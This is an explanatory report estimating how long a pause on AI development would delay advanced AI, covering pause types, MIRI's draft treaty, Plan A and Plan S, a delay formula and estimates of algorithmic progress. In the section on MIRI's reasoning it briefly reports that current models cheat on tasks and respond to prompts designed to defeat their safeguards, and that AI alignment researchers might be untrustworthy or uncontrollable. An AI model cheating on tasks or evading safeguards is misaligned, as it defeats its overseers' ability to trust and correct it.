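# How long advanced AI would take to arrive if development were paused

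## What a pause is, and what the estimates measure

Governments could pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Some people who have estimated the resulting delay expect a few years, while others expect 15 to 30 years or more.

The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how AI progress works. They also differ because people use the word "pause" for measures ranging from a limit on the largest projects to the destruction of chip factories, and because "the length of a pause" can mean at least three things. In the broadest sense, a pause is any enforced stop or limit on AI development. Most such limits would slow progress without ending it, since developers have more than one way to improve AI systems.

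### Compute, methods and the distance still to go

Developers improve AI systems by using more computing power, or *compute*, and by finding better methods and data. Researchers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training compute* is the amount a developer uses to produce one model, and *experiment compute* is the amount researchers use to try out ideas.

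*Algorithmic progress* is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods and data improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about three, citing historical trends. At that rate, if a model takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year, an equally capable one would take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

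*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. If a company doubles its training compute over a year in which methods improve threefold, its effective compute grows sixfold. If a law had held the company's training compute constant while methods improved just as fast, its effective compute would still have tripled. The *remaining gap* is the factor by which effective compute must still grow before anyone can build a particular system. Nobody can measure this gap directly because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities.

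The assumption that methods would keep improving just as fast is doubtful. The threefold figure measures *catch-up progress*, the fall in the resources needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has, and new capabilities may appear at a different pace. The figure also comes from years when compute was growing quickly. Some methods are *scale-dependent improvements*, which help more as training compute increases, so a pause that stopped the growth of compute might also slow algorithmic progress. Progress could slow further because of *diminishing returns*, where each improvement tends to need more research than the last.

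### Kinds of pause, from mild to strict

A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the compute used in a single training run or on the size of an unmonitored cluster of chips. A *compute freeze* stops the total compute available for AI development from growing but doesn't reduce it. The table lists these with the other measures people mean by a pause.

| Kind of pause | What it stops | What can still drive progress |
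|---|---|---|
| Ban on larger training runs | Any run bigger than the largest so far | Better methods; more chips for experiments |
| Compute freeze | Growth in total compute for AI development | Better methods, tested on the existing chips |
| Compute cap below today's frontier | Runs or unmonitored clusters above a low ceiling | Better methods, which raise what a permitted run can achieve |
| Ban on research | Work on more capable general-purpose AI | Secret research; larger runs, unless a cap accompanies the ban |
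| Dismantling the chip industry | Production of advanced chips, and perhaps use of existing ones | Hidden chips; methods that need little compute; rebuilding |

The top two rows differ because, under a ban on larger runs, a company could still buy ten times as many chips and use them all for experiments. It would also own those chips when the ban ended. A *compute overhang* is the compute or methods that accumulate during a pause and that developers can use as soon as it ends. A pause that leaves a large overhang may be followed by very rapid progress.

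Serious proposals tend to combine measures from several rows, because a research ban alone would still let companies train larger models with the methods they have, and a cap alone would still let them look for better methods.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the stricter proposals. It is meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces the rules worldwide.

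The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. This cap is below the frontier, since developers had already passed it when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

A second ceiling bars anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. If an H100 performs very roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a hidden cluster of that size could break the monitoring rule by passing 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the outright ban.

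The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Without these restrictions the hardware rule would not last, because methods improve threefold a year and inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one within three years to keep the same assurance. Existing models and chips stay in use. The MIRI team considered decommissioning the chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but judged that monitoring struck a better balance between safety and cost.

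### Plan A and Plan S

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action called Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 if the American and Chinese governments act decisively, and in 2030 if they don't. The group stresses that it is recommending the 2040 future, not predicting it. On its page for the scenario, it adds that Plan A makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

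The ten years have several phases. As the Japanese trade site ITmedia reports in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the two governments agree in 2029 to stop developing new models while existing ones stay in use. From 2030 to 2035 they allow gradual progress up to the level of top human experts. They keep that limit from 2035 to 2039 while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and relax it from 2040 if the results are good enough.

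Plan A therefore caps capability but lets compute grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold altogether. Companies may also keep developing algorithms if they publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The "dry tinder" of the title is the compute overhang that the plan would leave if the deal collapsed.

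Readers of the plan have described its length in very different ways. Semafor's *View* described a pause of "a couple of years". The plan caps AI at expert level for about five years and delays superintelligence by ten. Someone who saw only one of these numbers would get the wrong idea of the others.

The same scenario includes Plan S, a full shutdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the authors sympathise with Plan S but do not recommend it, because they think such a deal would be unstable and hard to win support for. But one of the AI Futures Project's authors wrote in the discussion under their announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

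A "full shutdown" of AI development may still allow chip production to grow. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040 Plan A* quoted a passage in which AI capabilities are frozen while chip factories keep expanding, slowly and under heavy regulation. The commenter objected that several more decades of better and cheaper chips would make progress much faster once the shutdown ended, and proposed shrinking chip production and banning research into more efficient chips instead. Another participant, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the factories and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. That participant guessed that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the scenario's authors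 replied that this would count as a variant of Plan S. Because "full shutdown" can mean either a growing chip industry or none at all, an estimate for one version has little bearing on the other.

### Three meanings of "how long"

A claim that a pause should, or would, last 20 years may mean that safety researchers need that long to finish their work, or that governments would keep to an agreement for that long before it broke down. It may also mean that someone would build advanced AI after 20 years while the pause was still in force, through slow improvement within the rules or through a secret project. The estimates examined here concern this last period, the one that depends on compute, algorithms and chips.

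MIRI's figure is mainly an estimate of how long safety research would need. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", meaning until people have developed and put in place proper safeguards. Their main reason is that alignment is probably a hard technical problem, one where it is difficult to be confident in any solution. Training sets the values of billions or trillions of internal parameters, which no one can interpret well enough to explain why a model made a particular choice. Developers have been unable to stop today's models from cheating on tasks or responding to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. The MIRI team expects harder problems in more capable systems, where people may not get a second attempt.

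They do not claim to know that the work will take decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough, so governments should prepare for a long pause and shorten it if they later see good reason. They also want "at least years" to address problems that would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy, including mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions include a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success and broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence.

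One reply is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves and finish it much sooner. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, that stronger ones would be more dangerous to create, and that researchers might be unable to trust or control either. Plan A, by contrast, relies on expert-level AI systems in closely guarded data centres to do much of this work. The dispute greatly affects how long a pause should be, but it doesn't directly affect how long a pause could hold back someone determined to build superintelligence.

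The MIRI paper does not estimate how long advanced AI would take to arrive under its own proposed agreement. It says only that the agreement's measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now. Its short estimates are for weaker arrangements. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates measure the time until a rival reaches the present frontier. The paper notes that it is unclear how long that rival would then need to reach superintelligence. The estimates therefore do not show that a pause would delay superintelligence by only months or a couple of years.

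The ten years of Plan A are not a forecast of this kind either, because in the scenario governments choose to lift the ceiling. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) is a better guide to what the plan's supporters think a pause could withstand, though Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, speaks there only for himself. He separates the risk that the deal falls apart politically from two technical limits on how long a pause could hold. The first is that inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips. He reports the project's calculation that a secret effort using them would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive breakthrough. The second is that chips and algorithms improve until academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, which he expects to become a pressing problem within a few decades.

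The larger figures also include both goals and estimates. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant described a version of Plan S as an attempt to delay advanced AI by more than 25 years, which is a goal. Another estimated that tight limits on the supply of compute would delay it by 15 to 30 years "in many worlds".

### Which system, and counted from when

"Advanced AI" also needs a definition, because the estimates depend on which milestone it refers to. The AI Futures Project uses several. An *automated coder* can take over the coding work of AI research. *TED-AI*, short for top-expert-dominating AI, is better than the best human experts in every field, and superintelligence is more capable still. If a pause began when AI systems were already writing most research code, the automated coder would arrive almost immediately, but superintelligence might still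 take many years.

AI systems that can do AI research may also speed up progress toward later milestones. Scher and colleagues think the step from automated AI research to substantially superhuman AI could take months or a few years, which is why their agreement aims to halt progress before AI research is automated. Under a pause, that step could take longer. One of the AI Futures Project's authors imagined a secret project in 2040, in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The project was still a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably need a few more to reach superintelligence. In that scenario, an estimate of the time to automated AI research would be several years shorter than an estimate of the time to superintelligence, even if both made the same assumptions about chips and algorithms.

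The time until advanced AI arrives is different from the delay a pause causes. If a pause begins in 2027 and someone builds superintelligence under it in 2047, the wait is 20 years. The pause has delayed superintelligence by 17 years if it would otherwise have come in 2030, but by only seven if it would have come in 2040. Someone who thinks the technology is far off even without a pause can therefore forecast a very long wait and still believe that the pause adds little delay.

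## The basic calculation: the remaining gap divided by the remaining speed

A rough estimate of the wait under a pause needs two quantities: how far effective compute still has to grow, and how fast it grows while the pause is in force. Dividing one by the other gives the number of years, T:

T = log G / (log c + s log a)

G is the gap remaining when the pause begins. The compute that developers may use grows by a factor of c each year, so c is 1 under a compute freeze. The usual yearly factor of algorithmic progress is a, and s is the share of its usual speed that survives the pause, ranging from 0 if researchers stop improving methods to 1 if they improve them as fast as before.

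The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. Effective compute grows by a factor of c × a^s in one year and (c × a^s)^T in T years. Setting the latter equal to G and taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula. At half speed, a threefold improvement takes two years, so the yearly factor is the square root of three, about 1.7, not 1.5.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose G is 1,000, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. The fourfold figure matches the trend in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, and Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure. The gap of 1,000 is a round number loosely connected to current trends. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and notes that it would be 1,000 times today's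 level by the end of the decade if that pace held. The report doesn't claim that this would be enough for advanced AI.

Without a pause, the wait is 3 / (0.60 + 0.48), or 2.8 years. The table gives the wait in years under two kinds of pause.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Compute freeze (G = 1,000) | Cap 500 times below the frontier (G = 500,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.3 | 12 |
| Half | 12.6 | 24 |
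| Quarter | 25 | 48 |
| Tenth | 63 | 119 |

The cap lengthens the wait because it sends developers back to smaller training runs, so better methods have to make up the factor of 500 as well as the original 1,000. MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP might be stricter still. A participant in the forum discussion *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guessed that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, which is 1,300 times MIRI's threshold. If so, the 12 years in the table would become about 13, and the 48 years about 51.

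The answer therefore depends little on the exact size of the gap. Under a freeze, doubling G adds about seven months if algorithmic progress continues at full speed, and two and a half years at quarter speed. Halving s doubles the whole wait. A tenfold error in G changes the estimate by about two years at full speed and by more than eight at quarter speed.

The freeze column also depends on how developers divide the chips they already have, because a company could still move chips from experiments and customer service into one large training run. A comment under *Takeoff speeds update*, a forum post that revises an older forecasting model, cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, in a year when OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute. OpenAI could have made the run about 17 times larger by putting all its compute into it. That one-off gain would shorten the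 wait by 2.6 years at full speed and about ten years at quarter speed. No company could go that far, since it would have nothing left for testing ideas or serving customers, but rules for a freeze would have to account for companies shifting chips this way.

### Faster algorithms and a fixed forecast date

Faster algorithmic progress would weaken a pause, but the effect is easy to overstate. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the upper end of the range that Genewein and colleagues report, and G stays at 1,000, the wait under a freeze falls from 6.3 years to 3.9.

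But sixfold progress a year would also shorten the time to advanced AI without a pause, from 2.8 years to 2.2. Someone who learns that algorithms are improving this fast and still expects advanced AI in 2.8 years must believe that the gap is about 6,900 rather than 1,000, because effective compute would be growing 24-fold a year. With compute frozen, algorithms would need 4.9 years to close that larger gap.

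Both answers are correct given their assumptions. The first suits someone who has an independent estimate of what advanced AI requires, and the second suits someone who starts from a forecast date. The second person doesn't need G, because the wait under a freeze is the wait without a pause multiplied by (log c + log a) / (s log a). With fourfold growth in compute and threefold in algorithms, the multiplier is about 2.3 if algorithmic progress continues at full speed, 4.5 at half speed and 9 at quarter speed. With sixfold growth in algorithms, it is 1.8 at full speed. Two people who agree on the arrival date without a pause can therefore expect quite different delays from the same freeze if they disagree about how much of today's progress comes from chips.

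### How uncertain the gap is

Researchers have tried for decades to estimate the compute that human-level AI would need, and their answers have changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts some of this history. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations the human brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into extra compute. Her median date was 2050.

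Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, built on this approach. He asked how much the effective compute used in training must grow to get from an AI that can automate 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to one that can automate all of them. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson drew on loose comparisons, such as the difference in brain size between people of different ability and the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. His estimate ranged from one to nine orders of magnitude (tenfold steps), with most of the weight around four. Under a freeze with algorithms still improving at full speed, one order of magnitude would take about two years and nine would take 19. At a quarter of that speed, the range would be eight to 75 years.

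A single assumption about present systems can change the estimate of the remaining gap by several orders of magnitude. *Takeoff speeds update* keeps most of Davidson's model but assumes that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. This lowers its estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, compared with roughly 10^27 for those systems. The remaining gap shrinks from a factor of a billion to a factor of 200,000, and the wait under a freeze that leaves algorithmic progress at full speed falls from 19 years to 11. The author says the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

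If effective compute then grew twelvefold a year, the pace in that post, a gap of 200,000 at the end of 2024 would shrink to about 1,400 by the end of 2026. This is close to the 1,000 in the worked example, but it supports that number only weakly because it depends on the guess about the 2.5%.

### Forecasts of arrival without a pause

The alternative is to start from a forecast date and work backwards. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for the automated coder, which it defines as arriving when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

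In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A reader commented that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now less than two and a half years away, which would put it before early 2029. Lifland acknowledged that the difference between his forecasts and Kokotajlo's had stayed about the same, and called this somewhat concerning.

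The August update also changes how the group estimates the effective compute an automated coder needs. The earlier method extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human would take. But nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. The group added two other indicators: the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

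The uplift method uses three estimates from Kokotajlo: AI now makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain (the speedup minus 1) must rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

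All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo treats as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the authors chose the inputs to each method by judgement, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The present uplift is also uncertain. A study by the evaluation organisation METR found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave a fourfold speedup. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

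The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), gets much later dates for a different milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before about 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

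These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century, so the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050. Combining the medians crudely would put it in the late 2050s. More recently, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported that the median forecast for AGI on the public forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033 as of early September 2026.

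The next table converts these dates into gaps, assuming that effective compute grows twelvefold a year until arrival. The last two columns give the wait in years under a freeze that begins in January 2027.

| Forecast without a pause | Gap in January 2027 | Gap in January 2029 | Freeze, full speed | Freeze, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April) | 40 | Already crossed | 3.4 | 6.8 |
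| Automated coder, mid-2030 (Lifland, April) | 6,000 | 40 | 7.9 | 16 |
| AGI, February 2033 (Metaculus) | 4 million | 26,000 | 14 | 28 |
| AGI, 2039 (Forecasting Research Institute, first quartile) | 10^13 | 6 × 10^10 | 27 | 54 |
| AGI, 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, median) | 10^25 | 5 × 10^22 | 52 | 104 |

The bottom row should not be taken literally, because hardly anyone who expects AGI in 2050 believes that it needs ten trillion trillion times today's effective compute. People with that forecast are more likely to expect growth in effective compute to slow, or to think that today's methods lack something that more compute won't supply. The conversion is most useful for forecasts of a few years, because present trends have a fair chance of lasting that long.

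The forecasts also differ in what they assume about government. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, which is the right baseline for the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has no such condition. If some of its experts gave later dates because they expect regulation, a calculation that starts from those dates counts part of the slowdown twice.

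### Starting in 2027 or in 2029

Every year of normal progress before a pause makes the gap 12 times smaller. If the gap is 1,000 at the start of 2027, it is about seven at the start of 2029, and without a pause advanced AI arrives late that year. A freeze that halves the speed of algorithmic progress delays arrival until 2039 if it starts in 2027, but only until 2032 if it starts in 2029. If the freeze cuts algorithmic progress to a quarter of its normal speed, the dates are 2052 and 2036. Starting two years later therefore shortens the delay by about seven years at half speed and 16 years at quarter speed.

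Under a cap at a fixed number of FLOP, by contrast, companies that build bigger data centres in 2027 and 2028 gain nothing from them once the cap applies, because the permitted run is the same size whenever the pause begins. Only the methods they discover in the meantime carry over. In the worked example, the gap measured from the cap falls from 500,000 to about 56,000 over the two years, a factor of nine rather than 144. If algorithms keep improving at full speed under the cap, advanced AI arrives at the end of 2038 whether the pause starts in 2027 or 2029. If they improve at half speed, waiting until 2029 brings arrival forward by two years, from about 2051 to 2049.

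Delay therefore weakens a low, fixed cap much less than it weakens a freeze, as long as governments impose the cap before anyone has built the system they want to prevent. They would also have to stop researchers from using the larger models trained in the meantime to get around the cap.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula uses constant speeds, but real speeds change. *Takeoff speeds update* projects that training compute will keep growing at its present pace only until around 2030, because the next generation of data centres would bring spending close to $1 trillion. For large gaps, this slowdown shortens the delay from a pause, since progress would have slowed anyway. With a gap of one million and constant growth, advanced AI arrives in 5.6 years without a pause and in 12.6 years under a freeze in which algorithmic progress continues at full speed, a delay of seven years.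 If annual compute growth drops from fourfold to 1.5-fold after three years, arrival without a pause takes 7.2 years and the delay shrinks to a little over five.

AI systems that help with research have the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they have begun to speed up progress noticeably, and in its model this speedup grows as an automated coder gets closer. A forecast that relies on such acceleration implies a larger gap than the constant-speed table shows, and a pause that prevented the acceleration would last longer. Diminishing returns could lengthen it further by reducing s over time.

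Growth in effective compute might also fail to produce the system in question. Lifland worries about a shortage of suitable training data, though his group's model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Halstead suggests that AI systems' judgement and alignment may improve more slowly than their technical skill, which may hold back automated coding. The AI Futures Project itself calls the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". If such an obstacle exists, the calculation gives the earliest date at which current kinds of compute and methods would be enough, and the true wait depends on when someone removes the obstacle.

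A sudden discovery could shorten the wait just as unpredictably. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches. Researchers at MIRI have long objected to this. In Astral Codex Ten's account of their view, someone might find a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, the method behind today's systems, which would make arguments about compute irrelevant. Their best-known analogy is human evolution, in which a modest change from other apes produced a species that could build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon.

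The formula can at least estimate the effect of a smaller surprise. Suppose that during a freeze someone finds a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100, on top of the usual improvements. If algorithms are still improving at full speed, the method saves about four years. At a quarter of that speed it saves 17 years, which reduces the 25-year wait in the worked example to eight.

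## How fast algorithms improve

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from released models. They fit a curve to each model's release date, estimated training compute and measured performance, then use it to estimate how much less compute a later model needs for the same performance. The main published estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is statistical noise, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

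### Where the threefold figure comes from

The usual source for the threefold figure is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper measures performance by *loss*, which is lower when a model better predicts the next word of a text. The texts were Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank.

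They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss L to a model's size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters on the right are constants. A larger model or more text lowers the loss. To represent better methods, the team multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so a 2020 model counts as larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. They then estimated the two growth rates by fitting the formula to the 231 models. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add up to a single rate for compute.

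The central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions of the equation gave nearly the same central estimate, but a range from 1.6-fold to about 250-fold a year.

This average describes the years up to 2023 and includes one unusually large step. The *transformer*, a model design from 2017 that became the standard for language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7). That equals nearly two years of average progress. A pause of several years might include another such invention or none, so progress could differ a lot from the average even if the average is correct.

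The fitted rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They warn that their results don't show that today's methods could make a tiny model match a huge one.

### A sixfold estimate, step by step

A later estimate uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first puts 179 models on a single scale of capability. Any one benchmark is too easy for the newest models or too hard for the oldest, so the paper uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

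The next step was to estimate how much capability increases with training compute when methods stay the same. Meta released its Llama models in families, each containing models of several sizes built with the same methods and data. Across three of these families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7).

They could then separate compute from everything else with the equation

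C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute in FLOP and k the 0.168 from the Llama families. The remainder, b, stands for the quality of methods and data. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. A year of better methods was therefore worth about six times the compute.

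The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain. Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain, because a lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family, the range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

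### Estimates from prices and from the cheapest models

Data on training compute are scarce, but prices can also be used to estimate progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year.

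Part of that fall came from shrinking profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of margins, the team looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. These models became about 4.6 times cheaper each year. Adjusting for hardware costs, which fall by about 30% a year, leaves an annual improvement of roughly 3.2-fold, with 90% intervals that together span 1.4 to 7.9. When the calculation includes all open-weight models, not only those offering the best value, it gives 1.9-fold on the mathematics test and no improvement on the science test.

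This figure is close to the older threefold estimate, but it concerns *inference*, the use of a finished model, rather than training. Cheaper inference would let people run more copies of existing systems during a pause, but it wouldn't by itself make a more capable system cheaper to train.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages their scores on ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. In an average that he weighted by his own judgement, it falls 57-fold.

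The individual lines range from 2.1-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest is based on only six models, released within seven months. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold a year and the average fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the figures were too high, because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks, may have seen the questions in training, and often use more compute to answer them. But the commenter also predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, so both agreed that catch-up is much faster than threefold a year.

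Anson Ho, first author of both the loss and the benchmark estimates, surveyed this evidence in *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, an early 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting all the compute used to train a model, including the later stages that teach it to reason.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
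| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given benchmark capability | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model with a given score | 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.4–7.9 (90%) |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute yet for a given score | 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2–200 (80%, around a forecast of 20) |
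| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training compute for a given capability | Recent years | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

### Progress at the frontier and behind it

Scher measured catch-up progress, which concerns capabilities that some model already has. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the highest capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because that would require experiments nobody ran, such as training a 2012 design with the compute of 2025. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with the Llama families. They and the 2024 team also express their results as compute savings at a level some model has reached, but their estimates are closer to the frontier rate than Scher's because they fit curves across models of many sizes to separate the effect of methods from that of compute.

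Catch-up should usually be faster. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know what to aim for and may learn how it was done. They can also use *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model, which DistilBERT could not exist without.

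Newer evidence also suggests that better methods do less to advance the frontier than to produce smaller, cheaper models that perform relatively well (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*). Scher mentions a possible effect in the other direction. If extra compute brings steeply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there could improve performance as much as a very large increase in compute would.

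Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the high estimates. When Ho, Denain and colleagues added known distilled models to their data, their estimate fell from sixfold to fivefold. This test is limited, however, because companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, even for their best models.

### Data, benchmarks and statistical assumptions

All the training estimates include gains from better data in algorithmic progress. The 2024 team says its method cannot separate improvements in the text from improvements in how well algorithms use it. Ho now suspects that data account for most of the measured progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, he argues, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often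 artificially generated text, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025) argues that large-scale purchases of data are more like compute than like research, because a company can keep accumulating data by spending money and cannot reduce it to a few ideas or a small amount of code. A pause that restricted only algorithm research might therefore leave companies free to keep buying expert-written exercises for their models.

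The choice of test also changes the result. Training a model to reason or write software can make it much more useful without improving its ability to predict Wikipedia text, so Redwood Research guesses that overall progress was about 4.5-fold a year in the two years before May 2025, even though progress measured by loss alone had probably fallen somewhat below threefold. The transformer's 7.2-fold gain is also specific to loss. An earlier study found that a transformer matched a 2014 model on a translation test with 61 times less compute.

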